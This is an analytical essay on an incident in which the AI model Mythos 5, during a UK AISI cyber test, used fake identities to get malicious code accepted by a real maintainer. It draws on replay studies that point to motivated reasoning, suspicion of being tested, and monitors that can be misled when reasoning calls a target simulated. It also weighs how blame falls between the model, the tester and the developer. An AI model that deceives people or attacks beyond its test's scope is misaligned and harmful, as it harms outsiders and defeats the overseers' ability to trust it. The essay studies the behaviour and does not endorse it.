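Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). This wording describes the model as something that can try to deceive people, rather than as a faulty component. On the functional view, that description is fair because the fake accounts could help only if they deceived the maintainer.

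The phrase also conveys a tendency to deceive people who stand in the way of a task, which a list of AISI's settings would not. AISI could close its internet connection in an afternoon, but the tendency would remain. It could do harm even in an office with no internet access, for instance if an agent falsely reported that it had made a backup.

The effect of this language depends on who uses it. OpenAI had both built and run its agents, so blaming them drew attention away from OpenAI in both roles. Anthropic had built Mythos 5 but was not running it. A developer that calls its own model dishonest comes close to admitting a defect in its product, and AISI had the most to gain from the phrase.

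In August, Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In July, it had also disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests with an outside evaluator, Irregular. Forkast reports that Anthropic described this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

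The facts may justify the different descriptions. Anthropic explained that in the earlier tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A model with those instructions has a better excuse for treating the people it meets as fictional. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had much weaker grounds for concluding that the maintainer was fictional.

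### Whether Mythos 5 was dishonest or mistaken

If Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, "dishonesty" may be too strong, just as nobody calls a chess player dishonest for setting a trap. AISI tested whether it did by replaying the incident (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from there. AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.

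They then let the model continue, using another program to simulate the responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Even after all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample.

The model also reasoned poorly. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been careless, one would expect some errors in the other direction.

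Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports calling this "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology. They also suggest an engineering explanation, that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The two accounts are compatible. A deployer can use the psychological one to decide how far to trust the reasons a model gives, and Anthropic can use the engineering one to decide what to fix.

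This matters to deployers in practice because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may let an attack through if the reasoning describes the target as simulated. That weakness supports DeBardeleben's demand that a reviewer have independent information, but finding it required studying how the model reasons.

The replays do not quite prove that Mythos 5 knew the truth and acted against it, because its answer to a separate question may not reflect what guided it during the attack. "Dishonest" is therefore a better description of its behaviour towards the maintainer than of its internal state.

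One result favours the component description. When the researchers also added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples instead of all 25. That rate is still alarming, and they tested the section only together with the 16 other additions. But the result suggests that an explicit instruction from AISI might have prevented most of the attacks.

| Description of the AISI incident | What it brings out | What it leaves out |
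|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 was dishonest | The same tendency could do harm in other deployments | AISI opened the internet connection and gave no instruction against deceiving people |
| AISI's test set-up failed | AISI could have protected outsiders whichever model it tested | Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the other models |

Neither description mentions Anthropic, which trained the model. In OpenAI's case, there was only one company to consider besides the agents. Here, a reader who shifts the blame from the model to the tester can still overlook the developer.

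### Why a newer model attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same replay on seven models. Six of them, including Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two Claude Opus models, frequently attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack in any of the transcripts. Only the model had changed, so something about the model must have made the difference.

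XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues think this realisation may be part of the answer, because Opus 5.5's reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, and models that suspect this generally do not attack. If suspicion explains most of the improvement, Opus 5.5 might behave worse in ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

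On either explanation, the model's dispositions were a cause of the attack. Someone who described Mythos 5 only as a component with too much access would miss this, and might replace it with another model just as likely to attack. AISI's settings were also a cause, because Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without internet access.

Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged other people's computers. The victims' most obvious complaint would be against AISI, which had given the agent internet access without monitoring it. They might also have a complaint against Anthropic, if a tendency to deceive strangers counts as a defect. The replays, in which Opus 5.5 did not attack in the same position, would support this second complaint. Anthropic could answer that Opus 5.5 came later, and that its better behaviour doesn't prove anyone knew how to achieve it when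 Mythos 5 was in training. The two sides would be arguing about what Anthropic could reasonably have done, and the victims would gain nothing by directing that argument at the model.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the model's failures at length but does not use the model's dispositions to excuse AISI. It maintains that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it is running.
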